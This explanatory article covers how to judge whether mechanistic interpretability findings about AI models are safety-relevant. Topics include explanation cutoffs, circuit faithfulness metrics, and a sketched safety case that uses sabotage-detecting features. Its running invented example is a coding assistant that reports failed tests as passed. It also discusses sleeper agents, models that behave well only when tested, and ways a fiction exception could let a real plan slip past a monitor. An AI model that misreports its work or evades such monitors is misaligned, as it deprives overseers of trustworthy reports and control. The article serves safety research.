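# Deciding when an interpretability finding about an AI model counts as safety-relevant

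## What interpretability findings are and what a threshold has to decide

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. It examines the numbers a model computes between input and output, while ordinary testing looks only at the inputs and outputs themselves. The field exists because developers design a training process that produces a program from large amounts of data, instead of writing the program themselves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind the resulting capabilities.

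A typical finding links something inside a model to something the model does. If that behaviour could hurt someone, a person has to decide whether the finding is solid and serious enough to act on, perhaps by retraining the model or delaying its release. This decision has become more pressing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved away from its long-term programme of full understanding and towards research that could help safety work within 18 months. One reason is that more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that AI systems have recently shown real misbehaviour, in some cases trying to cover up disallowed actions, so investigators want to know what happened inside the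 model at the time.

### What researchers look at inside a model

Most of the examples can use one invented case, in which a language model working as a coding assistant runs a programmer's tests and sometimes reports that failed tests passed.

A language model reads text as tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to these numbers, and the last layer turns them into a prediction of the next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In the invented case, there might be several thousand activations per layer just before the assistant writes "passed". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, that researchers can analyze these numbers because the model's components all add their results to a running total. Attention heads move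 information from one token's position to another, and other components transform the information at a single position. Researchers can separate the total into these contributions and study each one.

A single number in the activations, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and letting the directions overlap slightly. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept. For example, the invented assistant might have a feature whose strength rises whenever the test log shows a failure. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that strengthening or suppressing a feature changes what the model does. They warn that a direction found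 for one concept may be only one of several ways the model represents it.

Looking for features one at a time is slow, so researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to find many at once. This network learns a very large set of directions, called a feature dictionary, and reconstructs the model's activations as sums of a few of them. A dictionary for the invented assistant might have an entry for failing tests among many thousands for file paths, error messages and polite phrases. A clear label on an entry does not by itself show that the model uses that feature, since many of the extracted features may play no causal part in the original model.

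A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to a researcher, carries out one behaviour. In the invented assistant, a circuit might run from components that process the test log, through others that detect the failure, to those that determine the report's wording.

Researchers test such accounts by intervening on the model. One way is ablation, which replaces an internal value with a neutral or unrelated one to see what changes. For example, someone could fix the assistant's "failing test" feature at its average value and check whether the false reports stop. A probe, which involves no intervention, is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. For the invented assistant, it might output a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the current report is to be false. A probe that works well shows that the activations contain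 the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even be detecting something else that merely tends to accompany the property.

Both kinds of test are easier to trust after researchers have tried them on a case where they already know the answer. They create such cases with model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular fault. For example, they could train a copy of the assistant to report false passes whenever a file contains a certain comment, then check whether a method finds the connection.

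### Explaining a behaviour and judging its danger

Researchers can use these tools to try to determine whether a mechanism explains a behaviour. Whether the behaviour is dangerous is a separate question, but people often confuse the two questions and assume that a circuit is important because it is well established.

Researchers can be very confident in an interpretability finding that calls for no safety response. Induction heads are a standard example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with this circuit will predict C. In a small two-layer model, the circuit consists of two attention heads. The first records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C carries the information that B preceded it. The second, the induction head, attends to the position whose preceding token matches the current token, B, and makes the model more likely to predict the token there,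 C. Barez and colleagues report that these two heads are sufficient for the behaviour in the small model and that ablation experiments support this account, though larger models do something more complicated. However well established the finding is, it gives people responsible for safety no reason to act, because continuing a repeated pattern harms no one. Sharkey and colleagues recount another example, in which a small model learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. The method is harmless, even though it is very different from how people usually calculate.

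A finding can also matter for safety when it explains little. "Sleeper agents" are models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests of their outputs fail to reveal. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that this behaviour can be detected from the model's activations. Unlike a circuit, this kind of detection gives no step-by-step account of how the model arrives at the deception, so anyone who demanded a full explanation would have ignored it. Or suppose that ablating the "failing test" feature in the invented assistant removes only a small part of the false reports. That result is a poor explanation of the reports, but it suggests that in at least some cases the assistant's activations represented the failure before the assistant wrote "passed". This is more troubling than a simple misreading of the log, and the false reports continue whether or not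 anyone can explain them.

How dangerous a false pass is depends mostly on facts outside the model. A false pass that wastes an evening on a hobby project could injure a patient if it occurs in software that controls an infusion pump. The same circuit can produce both, and measuring activations won't distinguish them.

The questions are connected when someone offers a finding as evidence that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after analyzing 30% of a model's computation. The circuit could be in the other 70%, so the low degree of explanation undermines the conclusion, which it did not do in the sleeper-agent case. Incomplete understanding weakens a claim that a model is safe much more than a claim that something is wrong with it, so a single standard of proof for both will be too lax for the first or too strict for the second.

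### Three thresholds, and who sets them

Writers on these subjects use "threshold" for several different numbers, which have different units and are controlled by different people. It helps to give three of them separate names.

The explanation cutoff, which the researcher sets, is the score above which someone accepts a mechanism as explaining a behaviour. The score is usually a share, such as the share of the invented assistant's false reports that a proposed circuit reproduces when it runs alone. Researchers also make smaller numerical choices earlier that affect the result. For instance, an automatic method called ACDC tests a model's connections one by one and drops each connection whose replacement changes the output by less than a preset amount. Barez and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to this setting. Two researchers with the same explanation cutoff may therefore test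 different circuits against it.

The alarm threshold is the detector reading above which a case gets flagged or stopped, and the detector's operator sets it. In the invented case, the detector is the probe, whose output is between 0 and 1. If the operator sets the threshold low, programmers will waste time checking honest reports, but if it is high, false passes will go unflagged. The operator can make this choice without knowing how the assistant comes to make false reports. A probe can be a useful detector even if nobody fully understands it, as long as its error rates are known. Monitoring a circuit may take too much computation for it to be useful as a detector, however well the circuit is explained.

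Risk tolerance is the expected harm that a decision-maker is willing to accept. The decision-maker may be the head of a company that develops models, a hospital that wants to use one, or a regulator. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants, describes risk assessment as working out how severe and how likely a harm is in order to tell whether it crosses a threshold that demands action. It adds that these thresholds are often measurable indicators, such as the results of model evaluations. Such an indicator stands in for the decision-maker's judgement about how much harm is acceptable in return for what benefit. Interpretability can improve the estimate of how likely a harm is, but it cannot settle that judgement.

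Influence among the three runs mainly from the decision-maker to the researcher and the operator. A decision-maker who tolerates little harm has good reason to demand a higher explanation cutoff before believing a reassuring claim, and to have the operator lower the alarm threshold so that fewer cases go unflagged. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, uses this kind of reasoning. But if the circuit in the invented assistant clears the researcher's cutoff, it would be a mistake to infer from that whether the company should ship the assistant. This mistake is easiest to make in a small team, where one person may hold all three roles.

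### The missing standard for explanation

Even the explanation cutoff has no conventional value like the ones many sciences use for statistical significance. Barez and colleagues propose a framework for judging interpretability claims on five dimensions: whether the scores given to components match their real effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the finding is, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can use the result. Values near 1 are good in their formulas, but they don't set a pass mark. One formula also needs a minimum effect size that counts as meaningful, which they leave as a symbol for the user to fill in. They say that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, but that range describes what researchers tend to get and doesn't establish how much would be enough.

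The survey lists "threshold arbitrariness" among the limitations of its own framework: thresholds such as the accuracy that counts as success may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration. Calibrating them would mean checking, on cases where the truth is known, how often explanations that scored above a given level were right. The survey later recommends that developers generally be free to deploy AI services on the basis of "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds", with exceptions such as high-stakes domains. This recommendation is hard to square with the limitation, because the field does not yet have rigorously defined thresholds for explanation scores.

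Peer review does not fill the gap. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how neural networks carry out the same mathematical task. A third study showed that both were partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. The task was a harmless toy problem, and the researchers had no deadline. Someone who had to decide about a deployed model before the third study would have had two credible papers and no way to choose between them.

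Lan and colleagues do not ask for a numerical cutoff. They say the field has no wide agreement on good standards, and the guidelines they sketch concern procedure: testing an explanation on fresh data, running the method on a random model to check that it fails there, and reporting negative cases. Their precedents from other fields are similar. They cite minimum reporting rules for a type of genetics experiment and a scheme clinicians use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. They worry that passing a checklist will make a study seem more rigorous than it is, and a universal cutoff would create the same risk.

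*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, however, argues for numerical bars that researchers fix before they begin the analysis. Without one, a researcher whose claim falls short can restate it in a weaker form without saying so, and a sceptical reader cannot tell a real mechanism from an explanation fitted to noise. The choice of measure also matters. The study rejects bars based on probe accuracy because a powerful enough probe can score well through its own capacity to learn. The study makes a good case for committing to a number early, but it does not show that any particular number is right, and a bar that one project sets for itself does not bind other projects.

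A web search and a news search found no explanation cutoff published by a standards body or a laboratory since the survey, though two searches are weak evidence that none exists. Laboratories have proposed other kinds of numbers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On OpenAI's internal test data, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 in logarithmic form, where lower values mean better prediction, and the company expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.68 and 0.7. These values track how capable a model is. The proposed limits would hold capability back until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone".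 Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, but he gave no figure. According to an AI-assisted summary of another post from the company, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also wants the first shared check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but leaves the exact threshold open.

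Risk tolerance is hardly more settled. Song and colleagues listed developing technical "red lines" or risk thresholds as future work. More than a year later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. Her complaint also applies to a single interpretability finding, because a threshold can't be applied until someone has written down what the finding is supposed to show, about which model and on which inputs.

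## Stating the claim and grading how much concern it warrants

Suppose the company behind the invented coding assistant finds in its logs that the assistant reports failed tests as passed in about 1 session in 100,000. Researchers would have to search roughly ten million sessions to collect a hundred natural examples, so they write prompts that provoke the behaviour instead. For instance, they tell the assistant that the release is already late and everyone is waiting for a clean run. False passes are common on these prompts. By ablating components one by one, the researchers find a candidate circuit that seems to push the report towards "passed" even though the test log shows a failure.

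One of them then announces that the team has "found the deception circuit". The announcement doesn't specify which release of the assistant it concerns, whether it covers ordinary sessions or only the provoking prompts, or whether the circuit causes all the false passes or is merely related to them. Readers will interpret the claim differently, and weak evidence can be taken as support for a strong claim that nobody tested.

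Published research has the same problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, the assumptions under which a good score would identify a cause. Many of the papers treated a score as support for a causal claim. A second audit, in which two people coded a sample of 30, found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal and what it assumes, stress-test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

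The word "deception" in the announcement is a further claim. Mechanistic Validity, a website about how to judge claims about circuits, treats such a label as a hypothesis that needs a rule tying it to something measurable. For the invented assistant, the rule might be that the circuit is active when the assistant has registered the failure and reports a pass anyway, and inactive when it has misread the log. Until someone tests whether the circuit behaves this way, "a circuit involved in false passes" is the better name.

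The website's main pages name no author, and searches found no paper or person behind it. The Mechanistic Validity taxonomy is dated May 2026, and the site still looks like a working document, since one page counts four types of validity where others count five. Its criteria have no institutional authority, so their merit depends on the reasons the site gives for them, several of which are good.

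### Four claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim the hypothetical team could make is that the assistant represents a concept, such as "this test failed". A stronger claim is that the representation, or the circuit, influences the reports. A still stronger claim is that the circuit is the main cause of the false passes, and the strongest is that it is the only mechanism in the model that produces them.

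To claim that a model represents a concept, researchers need a probe or feature whose activity tracks the concept on inputs that weren't used to find that probe or feature. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page, which sorts claims into five tiers by their evidence, gives an example from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One feature responds mostly to nouns, and its strength rises with the model's confidence on grammatical tasks. The feature may be tracking how common a word is rather than whether it is a noun, so the claim that it represents nouns stays in the lowest tier, "Proposed", until somebody intervenes on the feature.

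To show influence, researchers ablate or strengthen the component and see whether the behaviour changes. The change should be larger than that from ablating the same number of randomly chosen components, because damaging a network almost anywhere will change something. The *Verdicts* page puts most published circuit findings at this level. Even a large effect can mislead, and *When Circuits Are Too Broad* lists several ways an intervention can change the target behaviour when researchers haven't found its mechanism, along with proposed controls. The effect should survive irrelevant rewording, be absent on similar inputs where the mechanism should play no part, leave other abilities intact, and exceed what simpler methods achieve. For example, if ablating the invented circuit ended the false passes only because the assistant no longer reported test results, a study that counted only false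 passes would record a complete success.

Calling the circuit the main cause requires more evidence. The circuit should produce most of the false passes when it runs alone (sufficiency), most of them should disappear when researchers remove it (necessity), and it should not have the same effect on unrelated behaviours (specificity). Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency* illustrates specificity with a circuit that recovers 90% of the target behaviour and 85% of an unrelated one. One way to express the difference is a selectivity ratio, which is the target score minus the unrelated score, divided by the target score. The ratio here is about 0.06, whereas a circuit that recovered none of the unrelated behaviour would score 1. A circuit with such a low ratio is probably general machinery that many tasks use.

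A claim that something is the "main" cause or role also has to specify the inputs it applies to. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* discusses a study by McDougall and colleagues, who described the main role of one attention head as suppressing the repetition of earlier words. Their figure for the head's impact covered 76.9% of a curated set of prompts. That is a strong result on those prompts, but it leaves nearly a quarter of them unexplained and doesn't establish what the head mainly does in ordinary text. The invented team has a worse version of this problem, because its prompts put the assistant under pressure to please, while a false pass in an ordinary session might come from a long log that the assistant lost track of. The circuit could therefore be the main cause of the provoked false passes without contributing to those in ordinary sessions.

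The claim that nothing else produces the behaviour is different in kind, because it covers every mechanism the researchers did not find. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) makes this difference precise for circuit size. A researcher can establish that some circuit of at most a given size is sufficient with one example, found by any method, but establishing that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller circuit. The total work is the sum of the work needed to rule out each one, and it grows quickly. A model with only 100 components has about 17 trillion subsets of ten.

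There is also little reason to expect a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour. Mechanistic Validity credits them with showing that several circuits can be equally faithful for the same task. Researchers sometimes agree on a circuit's components but not on what those components do. For example, a circuit that helps a model write documentation for computer code may keep track of which variable is which, or it may copy whatever stands at a fixed distance. The published experiments fit both accounts. Prompts on which the two accounts predict different outputs would distinguish them, but according to the *Verdicts* page nobody has run that test.

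A model can also have backup mechanisms. The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and that when researchers ablate these heads, backup heads that had seemed unnecessary take over. Lan and colleagues ran their audit checklist on a toy explanation of this circuit. The explanation passed most items but contained no evidence that the researchers had tried different random starting points, or had checked what happens when the search must drop one of two components that look equally dispensable. Without those checks, the reported circuit may be one of several equally plausible ones.

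The claim the invented team needs depends on what it wants to do. Evidence of influence may be enough to justify holding back a release while people investigate. If the company retrains the assistant to remove the circuit and announces that the problem is gone, it assumes that nothing else produces false passes. Barez and colleagues note that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases even when the circuit is the primary mechanism, and a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions is an edge case. The company would do better to make a narrower claim about behaviour, such as how many false passes it found in a stated number of sessions after retraining.

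### Fixing the cutoff in advance

Once the team has written down the claim, it can decide what result would make it abandon the claim. According to the sufficiency page, researchers should report the "pre-stated threshold" and whether the circuit met it. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, the researcher names a specific numerical result that would count against the claim before collecting the data. The page gives the example of a claim that one part of GPT-2 Small plays a primary role in making verbs agree with their subjects. The test uses interchange interventions, which copy internal values from one sentence's processing into another's and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. The researcher commits to dropping the claim unless the score on 200 fresh prompts beats a random baseline by at least 0.10 in at least two of three runs.

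A researcher who doesn't commit to a claim early can quietly weaken it later, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* warned, and can find a respectable excuse for every disappointing result. If the circuit reproduces little of the behaviour, the researcher can call the mechanism "distributed"; if it also affects unrelated tasks, "general-purpose"; and if the results vary between prompts, "context-dependent". Any of these explanations may be true, but they are unconvincing when offered only after the score is known. A researcher can also rescue a claim by adding components, since a large enough circuit will reproduce almost any behaviour.

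Registering a cutoff in advance is not enough, because a researcher can miss it on one measure and report another that looks better. Mechanistic Validity therefore requires the metric and the dataset in advance too. Researchers who set any of these after the fact should say so. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, goes further and has researchers register their prediction before anyone generates the test data, then test it blind on models not used in the discovery. For a company with one deployed assistant, the closest substitute for such models is probably an earlier or later release of the same model.

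The invented team might write, "Running alone, the circuit will reproduce at least 80% of the false passes on 200 provoking prompts that we did not use to find it. If it does not, we will stop calling it the main cause." The 80% is an arbitrary choice for this example. The sufficiency page suggests 70% and calls that standard, but does not explain how it was derived. The commitment lets people outside the team use a failed test as evidence against the claim.

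The team should also grade how harmful the behaviour could be before anyone sees the score. Otherwise, the team may respond to a poor score by deciding that false passes were never serious.

### What "safety-relevant" meant in 2024

In May 2024, Anthropic made an early attempt to sort findings by their bearing on harm. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described feature dictionaries with up to 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues called some of the features "safety-relevant", meaning that they had a plausible connection to ways AI systems may cause harm. These included features for security flaws and backdoors in code, bias, lying, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content such as the production of biological weapons.

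The label therefore describes the subject a feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, and distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world. A model needs some representation of lying to summarise a fraud trial or warn a user about a scam, so it would be more surprising if a capable language model lacked one. The invented assistant likewise needs its "failing test" feature whenever it honestly reports a failure.

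For the features they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues tried to establish that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a related way. These are the claims of representation and influence. They tested representation on four features by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text that the feature clearly identifies. Strong activations fitted the proposed meaning well. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, and did not present them as typical.

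The feature names fitted weak activations less well. The feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge also responded, less strongly, to other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, argues that naming features from their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A bad name for a bridge feature is harmless, but someone who builds an alarm on a "deception" feature will also have to deal with its weak activations.

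Templeton and colleagues also reported that manipulating features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias changed the model's outputs, but this doesn't show how often those features drive harmful behaviour when nobody manipulates them. They acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The label "safety-relevant" is therefore a reason to examine a feature more closely, but it isn't enough to decide what to do when the feature activates.

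### Two grades of concern and the action for each

Later in 2024, Roger Grosse proposed a set of actions in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that sketched three possible safety cases. The first relies on interpretability and concerns a hypothetical future model so capable that its developer can't rule out sabotage. Such a model might slip vulnerabilities into the company's software, hide its abilities or aims during testing, or undermine the systems that oversee it. Grosse presented the sketch to get feedback, using invented evidence and optimistic assumptions about the experiments' results. He did not set a target level of risk, and he thought none of his sketches fully dealt with sabotage.

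The developer in the sketch begins by training feature dictionaries on all the model's layers and listing human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model that is not suspected of being capable of sabotage labels all the features, and the developer picks out those that match the list. The developer also adds features that become active when researchers instruct the model to misbehave or steer its activations toward misbehavior. People then examine the candidates and sort them into two grades.

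A feature is of moderate concern if a single activation is unlikely to indicate much harm, but frequent activation in one context might indicate a bad tendency. Grosse's example is deception. When such a feature activates, the system points this out to the user and, if the user has agreed, logs the conversation so that researchers have a varied sample to study.

A high-concern feature, such as one representing the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in harmless situations that a single activation justifies ending the session. Researchers then study the transcript to find the cause. If a privacy agreement prevents this, the developer contacts the user to work out a safe way to proceed. If these features activate "more than a handful of times" in internal or external deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. If researchers catch the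 model attempting something extremely harmful, the developer stops using that model and closely related ones and makes the information public.

Grosse intended session termination as a failsafe that should never be used. It can independently check the rest of the safety training only if that training has not used the features, so the developer keeps them out of training altogether. Otherwise the model might learn to avoid activating the features while still planning harm. Grosse conceded that this rule could have a serious downside if training on the features turned out to be useful, and that a weaker version might be enough.

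The developer also needs evidence that the features would catch a malign model. The sketch uses three model organisms for this, chosen to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. If features learned from the original model keep their meaning through later training, the developer can check them on these altered copies. If they don't, it can repeat the whole search on each organism without using information about how that organism was trained. In Grosse's imagined results, some of the features of concern activate every time an organism misbehaves and stay inactive in situations the developer believes to be harmless. Switching the features off prevents the harmful behaviour. That would be good evidence that the features influence the behaviour and are necessary for it in these three models, though three is a small sample for drawing conclusions about a model that became malign without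 anyone intending it.

Three other checks support the case. A model might behave well only when it recognises a test, so researchers adjust its truth-related features to make it confident either that it is being tested or that it is in unmonitored use, and compare how it behaves. They also estimate the smallest number of training examples needed to plant a hidden behaviour, and train the dictionary on enough data to learn features that rare. Finally, one team builds misaligned models and another tries to detect them using the full procedure. The builders know the procedure but not the specific features, and they must be able to explain how each fault could plausibly arise in training.

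The sketch is unusually specific about who does what after an alarm, but less specific about its thresholds. Grosse did not define "a handful" or say how strongly a feature must activate to count. A fixed count also means something different for a tool with a thousand sessions than for one with a billion, where even a tiny false-alarm rate would force a withdrawal.

### Fictional villains and features that almost never activate

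In the most awkward counterexample, which Grosse himself supplied, a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan will probably activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Under the sketch's rules, a user who asks for a chapter in which Voldemort plots a murder would have the session cut off. After a few more such users, the company would withdraw the model, even though it had only written fiction.

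The developer could move the feature to moderate concern, since a feature that activates often in harmless stories doesn't meet the definition of high concern. But then a real plan to sabotage the company would lead only to a highlighted message and perhaps a log entry, and the session would continue. Raising the alarm's activation threshold helps only if real plans activate the feature more strongly than fictional ones. There is no obvious reason they would, since a vividly written villain may well activate it more strongly than a quiet plan to alter one line of code.

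Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that features of high concern must almost never activate in ordinary use, but dictionary learning generally finds only features that activate on some of its data, and the methods for labelling features need examples too. The developer would therefore have to look outside ordinary use. It could learn features from the model before safety training, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. It could also prompt the model to behave badly, though a developer hopes that its model will refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to. All these methods depend on a feature learned in one setting keeping its meaning in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought a developer could gather enough evidence to believe that a feature probably transfers, but would find it difficult to become highly confident.

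He expected features of moderate concern to be easier. A model can lie harmlessly while playing a shady car salesman or a party game that involves bluffing, and these conversations provide plenty of examples for learning a deception feature. The same feature might also activate when the model assures a user that code with a backdoor is safe, but researchers would have to check.

Grosse agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem and might not be possible. He suggested that a combination of features, or a circuit, might succeed where single features fail. For example, the alarm could go off when a feature for harmful intent is active and features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. This rule would not flag the Voldemort chapter. It also eases Goldowsky-Dill's problem, though neither of them said so, because fictional villains supply examples from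 which a dictionary could learn the intent feature.

The drawback of the combined rule is that anything that activates the fiction features now switches off the alarm, including a user's request for a "story" that contains a working attack plan, or a model pursuing a real aim while playing a character. Researchers would have to test the fiction features as carefully as the intent feature, since a mistake in either can hide a real plan. Some of the model organisms would also need to misbehave during role-play so that the validation tests the exception.

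A combination also suits the invented assistant better than any single feature. Its "failing test" feature is active in every honest report of a failure, so an alarm on that feature alone would be useless. A rule that triggers when the feature is active and the assistant reports "passed" comes much closer to the behaviour that worries the company. For most users this would be a moderate concern, and a warning next to the report would be sensible. If the company graded it as high and the assistant handled a million sessions a day, the rule would end about ten sessions daily even without false alarms, and the company would have to withdraw the assistant within a day or so. The definition of moderate concern does not fit infusion-pump software, though, so the company has to specify the use as well as the mechanism when it assigns a grade.

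## Measuring how much of a behaviour a circuit explains

Researchers usually switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They can then compare that percentage with a cutoff, such as the invented team's 80%. The result depends on several choices that the percentage alone doesn't show.

### From a task to a score

Researchers first choose the task, meaning the inputs on which they test the circuit. The team uses 200 provoking prompts, each with a failed test in the log, that it did not use to find the circuit.

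The team then needs a metric, a number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour on a prompt. Counting false passes is crude, because the probability of "passed" can fall a good deal without changing the word the assistant writes. Circuit studies often use the logit difference instead. A model's last layer gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits determines how much more probable one token is than the other. The team subtracts the logit of "failed" from the logit of "passed" at the point where the report states the result.

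Finally, the team ablates everything outside the circuit by replacing each component's output with its average over a varied set of sessions, so that the output carries no information about the particular prompt. Other replacement values can give different scores. The team repeats the measurement with only the circuit ablated, and again with every component ablated. The results below are all invented.

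| What the team leaves working | Average logit difference | Probability of "passed" relative to "failed" at that value |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 4.0 | 55 times |
| The circuit alone | 3.3 | 27 times |
| Everything except the circuit | 2.6 | 13 times |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.6 times |

The last row matters because the ablated model still leans slightly towards "passed", and the circuit should get no credit for that. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore subtract this baseline. If m is the metric, M the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with everything ablated, then

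faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

For the invented circuit, this is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 80%. The same formula also measures sufficiency. Usage varies, though, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary.

For necessity, the team uses the score of the model without the circuit, written M∖C:

necessity = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

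Here it is (4.0 − 2.6) / 3.5 = 1.4/3.5 = 40%. Marks and colleagues give the same information by reporting the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which would be 60% here and would ideally be 0%.

Barez and colleagues give simpler formulas that leave out the baseline. They define sufficiency as m(C)/m(M), which is 82.5% for the invented circuit, and necessity as 1 − m(M∖C)/m(M), which is 35%. The choice of formula can change whether a circuit meets a cutoff, so the team has to fix both in advance. For example, a circuit that scored 3.2 alone would have a sufficiency of 80% by the simpler formula but 77% with the baseline subtracted.

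In Barez and colleagues' version of specificity, researchers ablate the circuit, record the size of the change in the target behaviour and in a set of control behaviours, and divide the first by the total:

specificity = |change in target| / (sum of |changes| over the target and all controls).

Suppose that removing the invented circuit lowers the false-pass metric by 1.4, a metric for summarising logs by 0.5 and a metric for writing code by 0.1. Specificity is then 1.4/2.0 = 70%. The score depends heavily on the list of controls, because adding controls can only lower it. A circuit that affects two behaviours equally scores 50%, and one that affects ten equally scores 10%. A few badly chosen controls can also hide an overlap. In *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes reproduced the model's pronoun-based predictions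 better than the circuit found for pronoun-based prediction. Some writers use "specificity" for a different test. *MechRL* (2026) calls a circuit specific if a random set of connections of the same size fails to reproduce the behaviour.

None of these scores tests what the components inside the circuit do, but causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, can. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what information each component carries, which implies that some inputs are interchangeable for that component. The researcher then replaces the component's activations with those from an interchangeable input and checks whether the behaviour persists. For example, if the hypothesis is that one attention head carries only the fact that some test failed, activations from a Python project with one failure should work equally well in a session about a Java project with three.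 If the logit difference stays near 4.0 after many such swaps, the hypothesis passes the test. If it drops, the head was carrying something else that the behaviour depends on. The test is weak when the hypothesis treats very few inputs as interchangeable, because it then allows few swaps that could disrupt the behaviour.

### The circuit that completes "John gave a drink to"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used scores of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild* to evaluate the circuit described earlier, which has to choose "Mary" over "John". They called the task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the other name from the logit of the correct one. Over 100,000 sentences, the full model's average difference was 3.56, and it preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

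The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name-movers make the correct answer less likely, perhaps because hedging helps the model avoid being confidently wrong. The seventh class consists of backup heads.

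To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the information about which name was repeated. The logit difference fell by 0.46. Without subtracting a baseline, they calculated that the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance.

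The 87% also depends on the MLPs, which transform information at a single position and which Wang and colleagues did not ablate. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads, and Wang and colleagues measured its score with everything else working normally. Other studies make similar allowances. Marks and colleagues ignore the first third of their circuits when they compute faithfulness, because the early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from the ones used to find the circuit.

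Wang and colleagues didn't regard 87% as proof that they had found everything. They pointed out that a model might contain two separate circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score and miss half the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model and compares the damage. If F is the average logit difference, the quantity

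|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every choice of K within the circuit. In the example of two circuits, removing the one the researcher knows about leaves nothing in the explanation, while the model carries on as before.

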